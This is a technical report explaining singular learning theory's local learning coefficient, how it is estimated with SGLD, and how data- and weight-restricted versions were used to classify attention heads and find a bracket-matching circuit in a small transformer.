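# Data-restricted learning coefficients and susceptibilities: linking a network's complexity to its behaviors

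## What a learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how models learn when many parameter settings give the same predictions, as is normal in neural networks. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory, and his review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) covers two decades of results. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures the complexity of a solution by how much room the parameters have to move before the predictions get worse. In the last few years, researchers have begun to estimate it for trained networks and for single parts of them.

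Two networks can predict equally well while one relies on a short rule and the other on many memorized cases. The same can be true of two parts of a single network. Someone who studies a particular behavior and wants to know how complex the part behind it is therefore needs a measure other than accuracy.

### Losses, heads and behaviors

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, while a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The model's loss on a dataset is the average of these losses. It depends on the network's adjustable weights w, so we write it as L(w), or L_n(w) when the average is over n actual samples. Training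 lowers the loss, and a checkpoint w* is the set of weights saved at some point during training.

Most of the networks in this report are transformers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a transformer as keeping a running vector, the residual stream, for each token position, with every layer adding to it. Each layer's addition comes from its attention heads, which are blocks of weights that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and from a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Pythia-1B, an openly released language model, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

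People can describe what some attention heads do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines an induction head as one that continues a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears. Other heads store multigrams, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) define in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* as common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "as far as … is concerned".

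Researchers often study what each head does by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and seeing which predictions get worse. Ablation measures how much the predictions depend on a component, but not directly how complicated it is. A head that applies one rule to any pair of tokens should be simpler, in some sense, than a head that stores each phrase separately. Wang and colleagues found that the learning coefficient matches this intuition in a small two-layer transformer. At the end of training, heads described by a simple algorithm, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower learning coefficients than heads that memorize multigrams.

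### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Suppose the checkpoint w* is a local minimum of the loss L, so no nearby weights have a lower loss, though many may have nearly the same loss. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights near w* whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, motivate the definition by counting bits. To single out the low-loss set inside a ball of fixed size around w*, one needs minus log₂ of the fraction of the ball that the set fills. A set that fills half the ball takes one bit, a set that fills a thousandth takes about ten. A solution that tolerates a lot of movement therefore costs few bits, and a solution that works only at a precise setting costs many. The drawback is that the count depends on ε, which is arbitrary. The way out is to ask how fast the volume shrinks as ε goes to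 zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient at w*, which most of the machine-learning literature calls the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant c is positive, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, where the logarithmic factor disappears. In that case, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to halve an error that is already small.

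A few losses simple enough to solve by hand make this concrete. In each of them the minimum is at zero.

With one weight u and loss u², the loss is below ε when u is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this set is its length, 2√ε, so λ = 1/2, and halving ε multiplies the length by about 0.707. With a second weight v and loss u² + v², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, and halving ε halves the area.

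Ji and colleagues use (u + v)² as their example of a loss with a redundant weight. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the points with loss at most ε form a strip along the line u = −v. The strip's length depends on the neighborhood but not on ε, and its width is √(2ε). Its area shrinks like ε^(1/2), so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 even though the model has two weights.

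A weight can also affect the loss only weakly. If the loss is u⁴, the permitted interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and halving the tolerance leaves 84 percent of the length.

Watanabe gives two rules for finding the learning coefficient of a loss built from terms in separate weights. If the loss is a sum of the terms, their coefficients add, and if it is a product, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The loss u²v⁴, which Lau and colleagues use as an illustration, therefore has λ = 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4. In a product, a tie for the smallest coefficient raises the multiplicity m. For u²v², both factors have coefficient 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. On the square from −1 to 1, the area where this loss is below ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and the logarithm appears because m = 2.

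λ does not depend on the constant c. The losses u² and 100u² have the same coefficient, although the interval for 100u² is ten times shorter at every tolerance. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, because such a change can stretch volumes only by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent. This is useful because rescaling the weights without changing the predictions cannot make a network look simpler. However, two minima with equal λ may have very different volumes at any tolerance used in practice. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume itself for this sort of reason, since it aims to compare networks that generalize well with networks that generalize badly, and their minima lie in largely unrelated neighborhoods.

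### Where counting weights goes wrong

The older measure of complexity in statistics is the number of parameters, d. It is the right measure for regular models, in which different parameters give different predictions and the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction, is positive in every direction. The loss near its minimum is then a bowl that rises in all d directions, so the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

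A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break both. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing the output. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the Lau paper, said in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that such generic symmetries are rather boring on their own. The theory becomes interesting because different solutions have different further freedoms, depending on how they model the data. His simplified example is a loss with ten weights that is a sum of only eight squares. Two weights are free, so the coefficient is 8/2, or 4, rather than half the number of weights, which is 5.

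*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) includes an experiment that shows how far λ can fall below half the number of weights. The model is a linear map from six inputs to six outputs, written as a product of two matrices with H hidden units between them, so it has 12H weights. The data came from a map of rank 3, which three hidden units can represent exactly. With H = 3 there are 36 weights, half of which is 18, but the exact λ is 13.5. Inserting any invertible 3-by-3 matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves the product unchanged, which gives nine free directions, and (36 − 9)/2 = 13.5. With H = 6 there are 72 weights, half of which is 36, but λ is only 17, an increase of 3.5 for the 36 extra weights.

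Lau and colleagues point out a second defect in counting weights. For a given architecture, d is the same at every minimum, so d/2 cannot distinguish one trained solution from another, which was the purpose of the measure.

A natural fix is to count only the directions in which the loss rises. The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the number of directions with quadratic curvature. If the loss is exactly quadratic, λ is half this rank. The rank correctly leaves out the spare weight in (u + v)², but it fails on u⁴, whose second derivative is zero at u = 0. There it leaves out u as if the loss were constant in that direction, although the loss does rise, only more slowly than a quadratic near zero.

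| Loss near the minimum | Number of weights | Half the number of weights | Half the rank of the Hessian | λ | Factor on the volume when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.707 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.707 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.841 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.841 |

The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, another popular measure of how flat a minimum is, does worse because it goes to minus infinity if any direction has zero curvature. This makes it useless for neural networks unless it is modified.

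In a regular model λ is d/2 whatever the data are, but in a singular model it depends on the data distribution. This is because the data determine the loss, and therefore which changes to the weights barely affect it. The same checkpoint can have different coefficients on ordinary prose and computer code.

Exact learning coefficients are hard to calculate. They require a technique from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, which changes coordinates until the loss becomes a simple product of powers, and each family of models needs its own calculation. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports exact results for reduced-rank regression (the family that includes Watanabe's matrix example) and for deep linear networks. For several kinds of three-layer network, only upper bounds exist, and the paper adds a new one. The true value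 is unknown for transformer language models, so it has to be estimated.

### The price of complexity

The learning coefficient matters beyond geometry because of a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability density φ(w) over weights. After n samples, its posterior density is proportional to exp(−n L_n(w)) · φ(w), so weights with low loss L_n(w) gain probability as data come in. Elliott and Murfet (2026) stress in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, with the loss as the energy.

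To compare two solutions, one adds up the unnormalized posterior density over a neighborhood of each. Minus the logarithm of that total is the free energy F_n of the neighborhood. The lower it is, the more posterior probability the neighborhood holds. Watanabe proved that for large n

F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ log n

and that this holds for singular models too, under some technical conditions. The formula leaves out a term of size (m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. If the model is regular, λ is d/2 and the expression turns into the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a formula that statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models.

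The term λ log n comes from the shrinking volume. With n samples, an excess loss much smaller than 1/n barely affects the posterior, so the posterior concentrates roughly on the weights whose excess loss is at most 1/n. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The one-weight loss u², which has λ = ½, can be checked exactly. The integral of exp(−nu²) is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is ½ log n less a constant.

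Suppose two solutions to the same task have λ = 10 and λ = 40, and the more complex one has a loss lower by 0.01 nats per sample. After n samples, the complex solution has gained 0.01n from better predictions, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 30 log n. At n = 10,000 the gain is 100 and the penalty is 276, so the simple solution is strongly favored. At n = 100,000 the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 345, so the complex solution is favored. The gain and the penalty are equal at about n = 31,000, where both are near 310.

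The odds depend exponentially on these differences, so they change very quickly near the crossing point. At 10,000 samples the simple solution leads by 176 nats, which means odds of e^176 to one. So the theory suggests that a Bayesian learner will jump from one kind of solution to another instead of drifting between them. The terms that the formula drops can move the crossing point in practice. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian updating, and whether it has the same preference for low λ is an open question.

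Complexity here is relative to a particular model, as an example from Lau and colleagues shows. They take a very simple function f₁, such as the identity, and a very complicated one f₂, such as a random lookup table, and mix them with a single weight, so that the model computes w⁸ · f₁ + (1 − w⁸) · f₂. At w = 1 the model computes f₁. Near that point the output changes in proportion to the change in w, so the loss grows quadratically and λ = 1/2. At w = 0 the model computes f₂. Near that point the output changes only like w⁸ and the loss like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. By this measure the random lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, and they suspect that the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a mixing weight. But the example shows that a low λ does not prove that the function a network computes is simple in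 any absolute sense. A low λ means that this model, with this way of laying out its weights, reaches the function easily.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Watanabe's original coefficient is defined for a model over its whole space of weights. A researcher with a trained network wants the value at the weights that training found. Lau et al. introduced this local version and a way to estimate it at the scale of modern networks.

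Their starting point is a modified posterior that stays near the checkpoint. This localized posterior has the density

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

The inverse temperature nβ sets how much a higher loss reduces the probability of a set of weights. A lower value lets the distribution spread further up the sides of the valley. γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the weights back towards w*. Without this pull, the distribution could move to another low-loss region, and the estimate would describe that region instead.

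The estimator compares the average loss under this distribution with the loss at the checkpoint:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( average of L_n(w) under the localized posterior − L_n(w*) )

The idea is that a small random displacement of the weights raises the loss only a little at a simple solution and a lot at a complex one. Multiplying the average increase by nβ gives λ̂. For the loss u², with the pull switched off, the density is proportional to exp(−nβu²). This is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), which is also the average loss, so λ̂ is 1/2. The same calculation for u⁴ gives 1/4. With the pull switched on, λ̂ for u² becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is slightly below 1/2 when γ is small compared with nβ and well below it otherwise.

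Another theorem of Watanabe's gives the justification for singular models in general. When β shrinks like 1/log n, the posterior average of n · L_n(w) equals n times the minimal loss plus λ/β, up to terms of smaller order. Subtracting n times the minimal loss and multiplying by β therefore leaves approximately λ. In the matrix experiment, Watanabe used a variant that compares two temperatures, on 100 datasets of 500 samples each. The estimates averaged 13.44 where the exact value is 13.5, and 16.53 (standard deviation 0.88) where it is 17.

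The average over a localized posterior can't be computed exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts at the checkpoint w*. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them towards w*, and adds random noise, so the weights keep moving but stay near w*. The average loss along this path, excluding the early steps, estimates the posterior average.

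Lau and colleagues define λ with a ball around w*, but the estimator replaces the ball with a soft pull toward w*. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ. Their evidence comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between and are among the few models whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates closely tracked the exact values in networks of up to 100 million weights, including at minima found by ordinary training.

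They also tried the estimator on ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small labeled pictures. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (all training settings) led to lower estimates of λ and to better accuracy on new pictures. In most of these runs the training loss fell to zero, so the networks differed in λ̂ but not in training loss. They had no exact value of λ to check the estimates against, and relied only on comparisons between networks that differ in one setting. For language models, Wang and colleagues likewise don't claim that the size of an estimate is accurate, since the true value is generally unknown, but they expect the estimates to rank two attention heads correctly.

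## Learning coefficients restricted to chosen data and chosen weights

The learning coefficient of a whole network summarizes in one number everything the network has learned. To study a particular behavior, researchers let only some of the weights vary, or compute the loss on only some kinds of text. Wang and colleagues introduced both restrictions in 2024 and tested them on the attention heads of a small transformer.

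### The definitions

Divide the weights of a network into the weights v of one component, such as an attention head, and all the remaining weights u. The checkpoint is then w* = (u*, v*). Let q be the distribution of the training text, and let q' be a second distribution, the probe distribution, which could be computer code, French, or the output of another model. L' is the loss on q'. Now hold u fixed at u*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of values v near v* at which L'(u*, v) differs from L'(u*, v*) by less than ε. The doubly restricted coefficient is

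λ(w*; v, q') = − lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ] as ε goes to 0

The unit is still bits per halving of the error, but the error is now measured only on q', and only the component's weights can vary.

If q' is the training distribution, the result is the weight-restricted coefficient, also called the weight-refined LLC. If v contains all the weights, it is the data-restricted coefficient, or data-refined LLC. With neither restriction, it is the ordinary learning coefficient. The definition always assumes that v* is a local minimum of L', which is harder to satisfy on a chosen subset of the data than on the training distribution.

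The estimator changes in the same two places. The localized posterior now covers only v:

p(v) ∝ exp( −nβ · L'_n(u*, v) − (γ/2) · ‖v − v*‖² )

The estimate uses the same formula, with L'_n as the loss. The researcher runs SGLD but discards the part of each step that would change weights outside the chosen set. The text for both the steps and the average loss comes from q'.

The coefficients of separate components need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. For example, the loss (u + v)² from earlier has a learning coefficient of 1/2. If only u can vary, the loss is quadratic in one weight and the coefficient is still 1/2, and the same holds for v. The two restricted coefficients add up to 1 because their sum counts the single constraint on u and v twice.

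A weight restriction shows how tightly the training data as a whole constrain a component, but not which data are responsible. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and trains on equal amounts of prose and code. The excess loss is 2a² on prose and 2b² on code, so it is a² + b² on the mixture. Both weights then have a weight-restricted coefficient of 1/2, which doesn't distinguish them. On code alone, b still has 1/2, but a has 0, because the loss on code does not depend on a and the permitted volume never shrinks as the loss tolerance decreases. The data-restricted coefficient of the whole model on code is 1/2, but this doesn't show which weight is responsible. Connecting a component with a kind of data requires both restrictions.

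With a data-restricted learning coefficient, the researcher chooses a subset of the data and measures how much freedom the weights have on it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) contrasts this with its own method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which searches for directions in weight space that one can remove on some inputs without harm, and finds the subsets of inputs as part of that search. The restricted coefficient can therefore test a guess about what a component is for, but the researcher has to make the guess first.

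### The true coefficient on a part of the data

Intuitively, a model should need no more complexity to handle code than to handle all of its training data, which includes code. One can prove this under two conditions.

The first condition is that the checkpoint minimizes the loss on every input. The ordinary loss, which compares predictions with the actual next tokens, rarely satisfies this condition. Ji and colleagues therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to the altered model's, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities have moved from the checkpoint's. This loss satisfies the condition because it is zero at the checkpoint and never negative on any input. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a "behavioral loss" with the same property, the average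 squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks.

The second condition is that q' makes up a fixed share α of the training distribution, with some distribution r making up the rest. Writing L_q, L_q' and L_r for the three losses,

L_q(w) = α · L_q'(w) + (1 − α) · L_r(w) ≥ α · L_q'(w)

because L_r is never negative. If the loss on q is below ε at some w, the loss on q' must therefore be below ε/α there. So the low-loss set for q at tolerance ε lies inside the low-loss set for q' at tolerance ε/α, and its volume can't be larger. The first volume shrinks like ε to the power λ_q, the second like ε to the power λ_q', and the factor 1/α changes only the constant. If λ_q were smaller than λ_q', the volume on q would shrink more slowly and at some small ε would outgrow the set that contains it. Hence

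λ_q' ≤ λ_q

The logarithmic factors in the volume law are too weak to affect this, and the same argument holds when only one component's weights can vary.

Bushnaq and colleagues reason similarly when they claim that the coefficient of the behavioral loss is equal to or higher than that of the training loss, because zero behavioral loss is a stricter requirement than an unchanged training loss. But their conclusion also needs an inequality between the two losses near the checkpoint, like the one above. Suppose a model has one weight and outputs w² for every input, while the target is always −1. The training loss (w² + 1)² has its minimum at w = 0 and rises from there by 2w² + w⁴, so λ = 1/2. The behavioral loss relative to the checkpoint w = 0 is w⁴, with λ = 1/4, so the stricter loss has the lower coefficient. This happens because the model can't reach its target. If a model fits its targets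 exactly, the two losses are the same function.

The ordering can also fail with the ordinary loss, because a checkpoint is then usually a compromise between kinds of text. Suppose half the data, A, has excess loss u² and the other half, B, has excess loss u⁴ − u². The loss on the mixture is u⁴/2, so u = 0 is a minimum with λ = 1/4. On A alone, u = 0 is a minimum with λ = 1/2. A therefore has a truly higher coefficient than the full data, because B's −u² term, which pushes u away from zero, cancels A's u² term in the mixture.

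The checkpoint may also not be a minimum of the loss on the chosen data. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² on A and (w + 1)² on B. Training on equal amounts of both leads to w = 0, where the loss on A is 1. If we estimate the coefficient on A with nβ = 10 and no pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler drifts to w = 1, where the average loss is 0.05. The estimate is then 10 · (0.05 − 1) = −9.5, which is meaningless as a measure of complexity because it is negative.

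### Estimates at a finite temperature

Even when both conditions hold, estimates can be in the wrong order. The true coefficient describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but an estimate is always made at a specific inverse temperature and distance from the checkpoint. For a quadratic loss, one can calculate the effect of this difference exactly.

Consider one direction in weight space with excess loss ½μu², where μ is the curvature. Let τ be the inverse temperature (nβ in the earlier notation), and let r be the sampling radius, the standard deviation that the pull alone would allow, so that γ = 1/r². The localized posterior is then a normal distribution with variance r²/(1 + τr²μ). Multiplying the average loss, ½μ times this variance, by τ gives the contribution of the direction to the estimate. With s = τr², which is the same as nβ/γ, the sum over all directions is

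λ̂ = ½ · Σ sμ / (1 + sμ)

Ji and colleagues give this formula and identify it as half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters. A direction with curvature far above 1/s contributes almost 1/2, which is its true coefficient. A direction with curvature exactly 1/s contributes 1/4, and one with curvature μ far below 1/s contributes about sμ/2. So if every curvature is small compared with 1/s, the estimate is s/2 times the sum of the curvatures, and it measures how steep the loss is on average. If s is large, the estimate is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature.

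In an invented example with two directions, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01 on the full distribution q, and 4 and 0 on q', a quarter of the data. These values are consistent because the other three quarters can have curvatures of 0 and about 0.013. The true coefficient is 1 on q, where both directions are constrained, and 1/2 on q', where only the first is.

| s | Estimate on q | Estimate on q' |
|---|---|---|
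| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.400 |
| 8.4 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| 100 | 0.745 | 0.499 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| True coefficient | 1 | 1/2 |

At s = 1 the estimate on the quarter is more than 1.5 times the estimate on the whole. The two estimates cross at about s = 8.4, and at s = 100 the estimate on the whole is larger, as it should be. The order is reversed at low s because the first direction matters only on q', so its curvature there is four times its average over all the data. The second direction, which makes q the more complex case, has so little curvature that it barely affects the estimate until s approaches 100.

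The formula also suggests a fairer comparison, between the estimate on q' at s and the estimate on q at s/α. By the inequality above, the curvatures on q, sorted by size, are at least α times the corresponding curvatures on q', so the first estimate can't exceed the second. In the example, the estimate is 0.400 on the quarter at s = 1 and 0.419 on the whole at s = 4. The factor of 1/α makes sense in Bayesian terms, since n samples of the full data contain only αn samples from q'. If the estimate on q' is still higher after a researcher raises the inverse temperature on q by this factor, resolution alone doesn't explain the gap. Either the checkpoint is not a minimum on every input, the loss is far from quadratic, or the sampling went wrong.

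The same arithmetic applies to two heads measured on the same text. If one head has curvatures 1 and 0.01 and the other has curvatures 4 and 0, the second has the higher estimate at s = 1 but the lower true coefficient. Wang and colleagues expect their estimates to put two heads in the right order, which is reasonable for heads with similar spreads of curvature but not guaranteed.

Quartic directions cause a related problem. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c. At tolerances well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. At tolerances well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and λ is 1/2. (The paper puts the crossover at the fourth root of c, but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.) They propose treating the coefficient as a function of the tolerance, λ(ε), and choosing the tolerance to suit the question.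 For example, someone comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights might use the typical variation between them. They acknowledge that how to choose the tolerance in general is an open problem.

### Sixteen heads in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues tried the restricted coefficients on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and about 3 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, a large collection of text that includes source code. They write head 6 of layer 1 as 1:6, counting both heads and layers from zero. Several of the same researchers had already divided the model's training into five stages. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then learns multigrams, then develops heads that attend to the previous token, which induction requires, then develops induction heads, and finally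 converges.

For comparison with the coefficients, they first classified the heads by ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions, out of 100,000 samples, that worsened most. They then sorted these predictions by pattern: repeated sequences, matching brackets and similar pairs, phrases with gaps, and plain phrases. Using these categories and the attention patterns, they identified two previous-token heads, one head that mostly attends to the current token, two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), and eleven multigram heads. Some multigram heads have recognizable specialties. Head 1:5 closes brackets and quotation marks, which account for 98 percent of its most affected predictions. Head 1:4 handles phrases from news articles and verbs with particles, such as "prevent … from".

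Wang and colleagues then estimated the weight-restricted coefficient of every head at many points in training. The heads' curves start out similar and then diverge, and heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape. When they ran a standard clustering algorithm on the curves, the clusters matched the head types. Four algorithms largely agreed, especially in layer 1, where the two induction heads separated from the rest every time. With more clusters, the bracket-matching heads 1:3 and 1:5 also formed a group. Heads 1:1 and 1:2 were grouped together too, although they have no obvious function in common.

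This is good evidence that the curves carry information about function, since the classification did not use the coefficients. But the test wasn't blind, because the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. Each layer has only eight curves, too few for the usual scores of clustering quality to work well.

They also counted the distinct multigrams among each multigram head's most affected predictions. Heads with more distinct multigrams had higher final coefficients, but there are only eleven multigram heads, and a list of 1,000 predictions can capture only part of what a head has memorized.

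### A higher estimate on code

For the doubly restricted coefficients, Wang and colleagues used samples of code from GitHub as the probe distribution. They predicted that multigram heads whose phrases are rare in code would have a lower coefficient on code than on the training text, and that induction heads would have a higher one because code constantly repeats syntax and variable names. The estimates matched both predictions.

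They also distinguished between the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. The heads finished training with almost identical coefficients on the training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the predictions that got worse. As predicted, the examples for 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters more than those for 1:7. This check is more convincing because it uses a different kind of intervention from the one that raised the question, but it relies on judging selected examples and covers only one pair of heads in one training run.

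The code coefficients led to a second testable prediction, about timing. The curve for 1:6 peaks several thousand training steps later than the curve for 1:7. To see when each head becomes useful, Wang and colleagues ablated the other one and tracked the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. This difference falls when the model learns to use earlier text. Whichever of the two heads was ablated, the fall coincided with the peak in the other head's curve.

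An induction head can have a higher coefficient on code than on text that includes code. The true coefficient couldn't be higher if code were a share of the training data and the checkpoint minimized the loss on every input, but neither condition holds exactly in this experiment. The loss used the actual next tokens, the code came from a separate dataset, and Wang and colleagues note that the checkpoints are unlikely to be minima. In such a case, the true coefficient on part of the data can exceed the one on the whole, as the weight u in the example above shows.

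But a finite s is enough to explain the result, even if the conditions hold. Some weight directions of an induction head may matter a great deal on code and little elsewhere. On code, the curvature in these directions is high and each adds close to 1/2 to the estimate, while averaged over all the text the curvature is low and they add little. The estimate is then higher on code, as in the invented example at s = 1. This means that random changes to the head's weights raise the loss on code faster than on average text, but not that the head needs more information for code than for all its text together. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the induction heads, informally, as differentially more important for predicting code than for natural language.

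Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe the same resolution effect in terms of patterns in the data. They tabulate the probabilities of the possible continuations of every context, then use singular value decomposition to write the table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. In Pile text, for instance, one strong mode connects "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the continuation "to". Their main theorem shows that if removing the weak modes from the data hardly changes the model's predictions and gradients, it also hardly changes the estimate. The bound on the change in the estimate grows with the inverse temperature. They conclude that the inverse temperature works like a resolution setting, and that an estimate at a low inverse temperature reflects only the strong modes.

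Restricting the data to code can therefore reveal patterns that are too weak to detect in the full text. If a mode consists of a single pair of tokens, where the second always follows the first, its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Suppose such a pair occurs only in code, which makes up 1 percent of the text, and has an overall probability of one in a million. Its probability within code is one in ten thousand, so the mode is ten times stronger there. At the same inverse temperature, the mode may affect the estimate on code but have no detectable effect on the estimate for the full text.

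The theory of modes also offers a possible answer to the problem that a checkpoint is not a true minimum. Chen and Murfet suggest that the checkpoint may be close to a minimum of a simplified loss that includes only the modes the model has already learned, and that the estimator responds to this loss. They consider this more reasonable than assuming that training found a minimum of the full loss, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

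Their theorem is hard to apply to real networks, however. It requires the gradient of the loss to change at a rate below γ/nβ, and this rate is at least as large as the largest curvature in the region. For their experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-1B, the limit is 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The one measurement they cite, for an image network with 270,000 weights, is about 150. In the two-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues found curvatures of up to about 5,000 during training, while their sampler settings put the limit near 7.

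This limit γ/nβ is also 1/s, the curvature at which a direction contributes 1/4 in the quadratic formula. So the theorem covers only cases where every direction contributes less than half of its true value, and in those cases the estimate depends mostly on steepness. For the two-layer model, only the quadratic formula and plausibility support the idea of a resolution setting.

Chen and Murfet remark that there had been little study of how the inverse temperature affects transformers, beyond choosing a value that works. Sweeping the inverse temperature would help explain the code result. If, at higher inverse temperatures, the estimate for 1:6 were lower on code than on the training text, the explanation by resolution would be right. The gap between 1:6 and 1:7 is a little easier to interpret, because both estimates use the same code samples and settings. Still, a gap at a single temperature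 can come from a few steep directions or from many shallow ones.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the data-restricted coefficient of the whole network on many other kinds of text, including children's stories, Wikipedia articles, several human languages and abstracts of scientific papers. These curves mostly looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics, which didn't surprise the researchers. The order fits the idea that mathematics is harder to predict well, but the estimates come from a single setting, and a steeper loss on mathematics would give the same order even if the true coefficients were equal.

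### A second model as the source of data

The probe distribution can also come from another model's predictions. Wang and colleagues used those of a one-layer transformer that they had trained in the same way. They kept the contexts from the training text but replaced the next token with the one-layer model's probabilities, and the loss became the divergence from those probabilities to the two-layer model's. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams but not induction, which needs two layers of heads, so the coefficient on this distribution should indicate how much a head contributes to simple multigrams.

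The curves on the one-layer data and on the ordinary text are similar early in training but diverge from the third stage. The one-layer coefficient begins to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 while it still rises for the heads in layer 1. The curves for the previous-token and induction heads were easy to explain, since these heads predict simple multigrams early on and later serve other functions. The fall in the layer 0 multigram heads was unexpected, because ablation showed that they help to predict multigrams all through training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads stop storing simple phrases and begin to pass information to the layer 1 heads, which use it for more complicated multigrams.

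This is the weakest use of the restricted coefficient as a measurement, because the two-layer model is not trained to copy the one-layer model. Once the two models differ, the checkpoint is no longer near a minimum of this loss, and the coefficient is hard to interpret as a complexity. It did pick out a group of heads and a time in training, but other experiments were needed to test the guess about them.

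Several of these supported it. At 8,500 steps, ablating head 0:7 mostly damaged the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, ablating it damaged the closing of brackets, as ablating head 1:5 did. The prediction of "ago" in phrases like "years ago" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0. Composition scores, which measure how strongly a later head reads from an earlier head's output, rose between the layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads during the fourth stage.

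The most direct test used artificial sentences with parentheses. Ablating head 1:5 raised the loss sharply. Wang and colleagues then ablated the layer 0 multigram heads only along the route into 1:5, leaving their other effects intact. For nested parentheses, this ablation began to raise the loss at about the point in training where they expected the heads to change roles. For simple parentheses, it also raised the loss somewhat during the fourth stage, but it had little effect by the end of training. They concluded that the two groups of heads form a circuit for more complex multigrams. To their knowledge, it was the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

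The restricted coefficients thus led to a finding that the researchers could confirm by other means, but it is less clear that the coefficients were necessary. Wang and colleagues compared the weight-restricted coefficients with the two usual kinds of ablation and with a third, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. The third kind ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the coefficients. Ablation was better at showing that head 0:0 behaves differently from its neighbors through much of training, when it attends to spaces, while the coefficients were better at singling out induction head 1:6 and the current-token head. Ablation also generally takes less compute.

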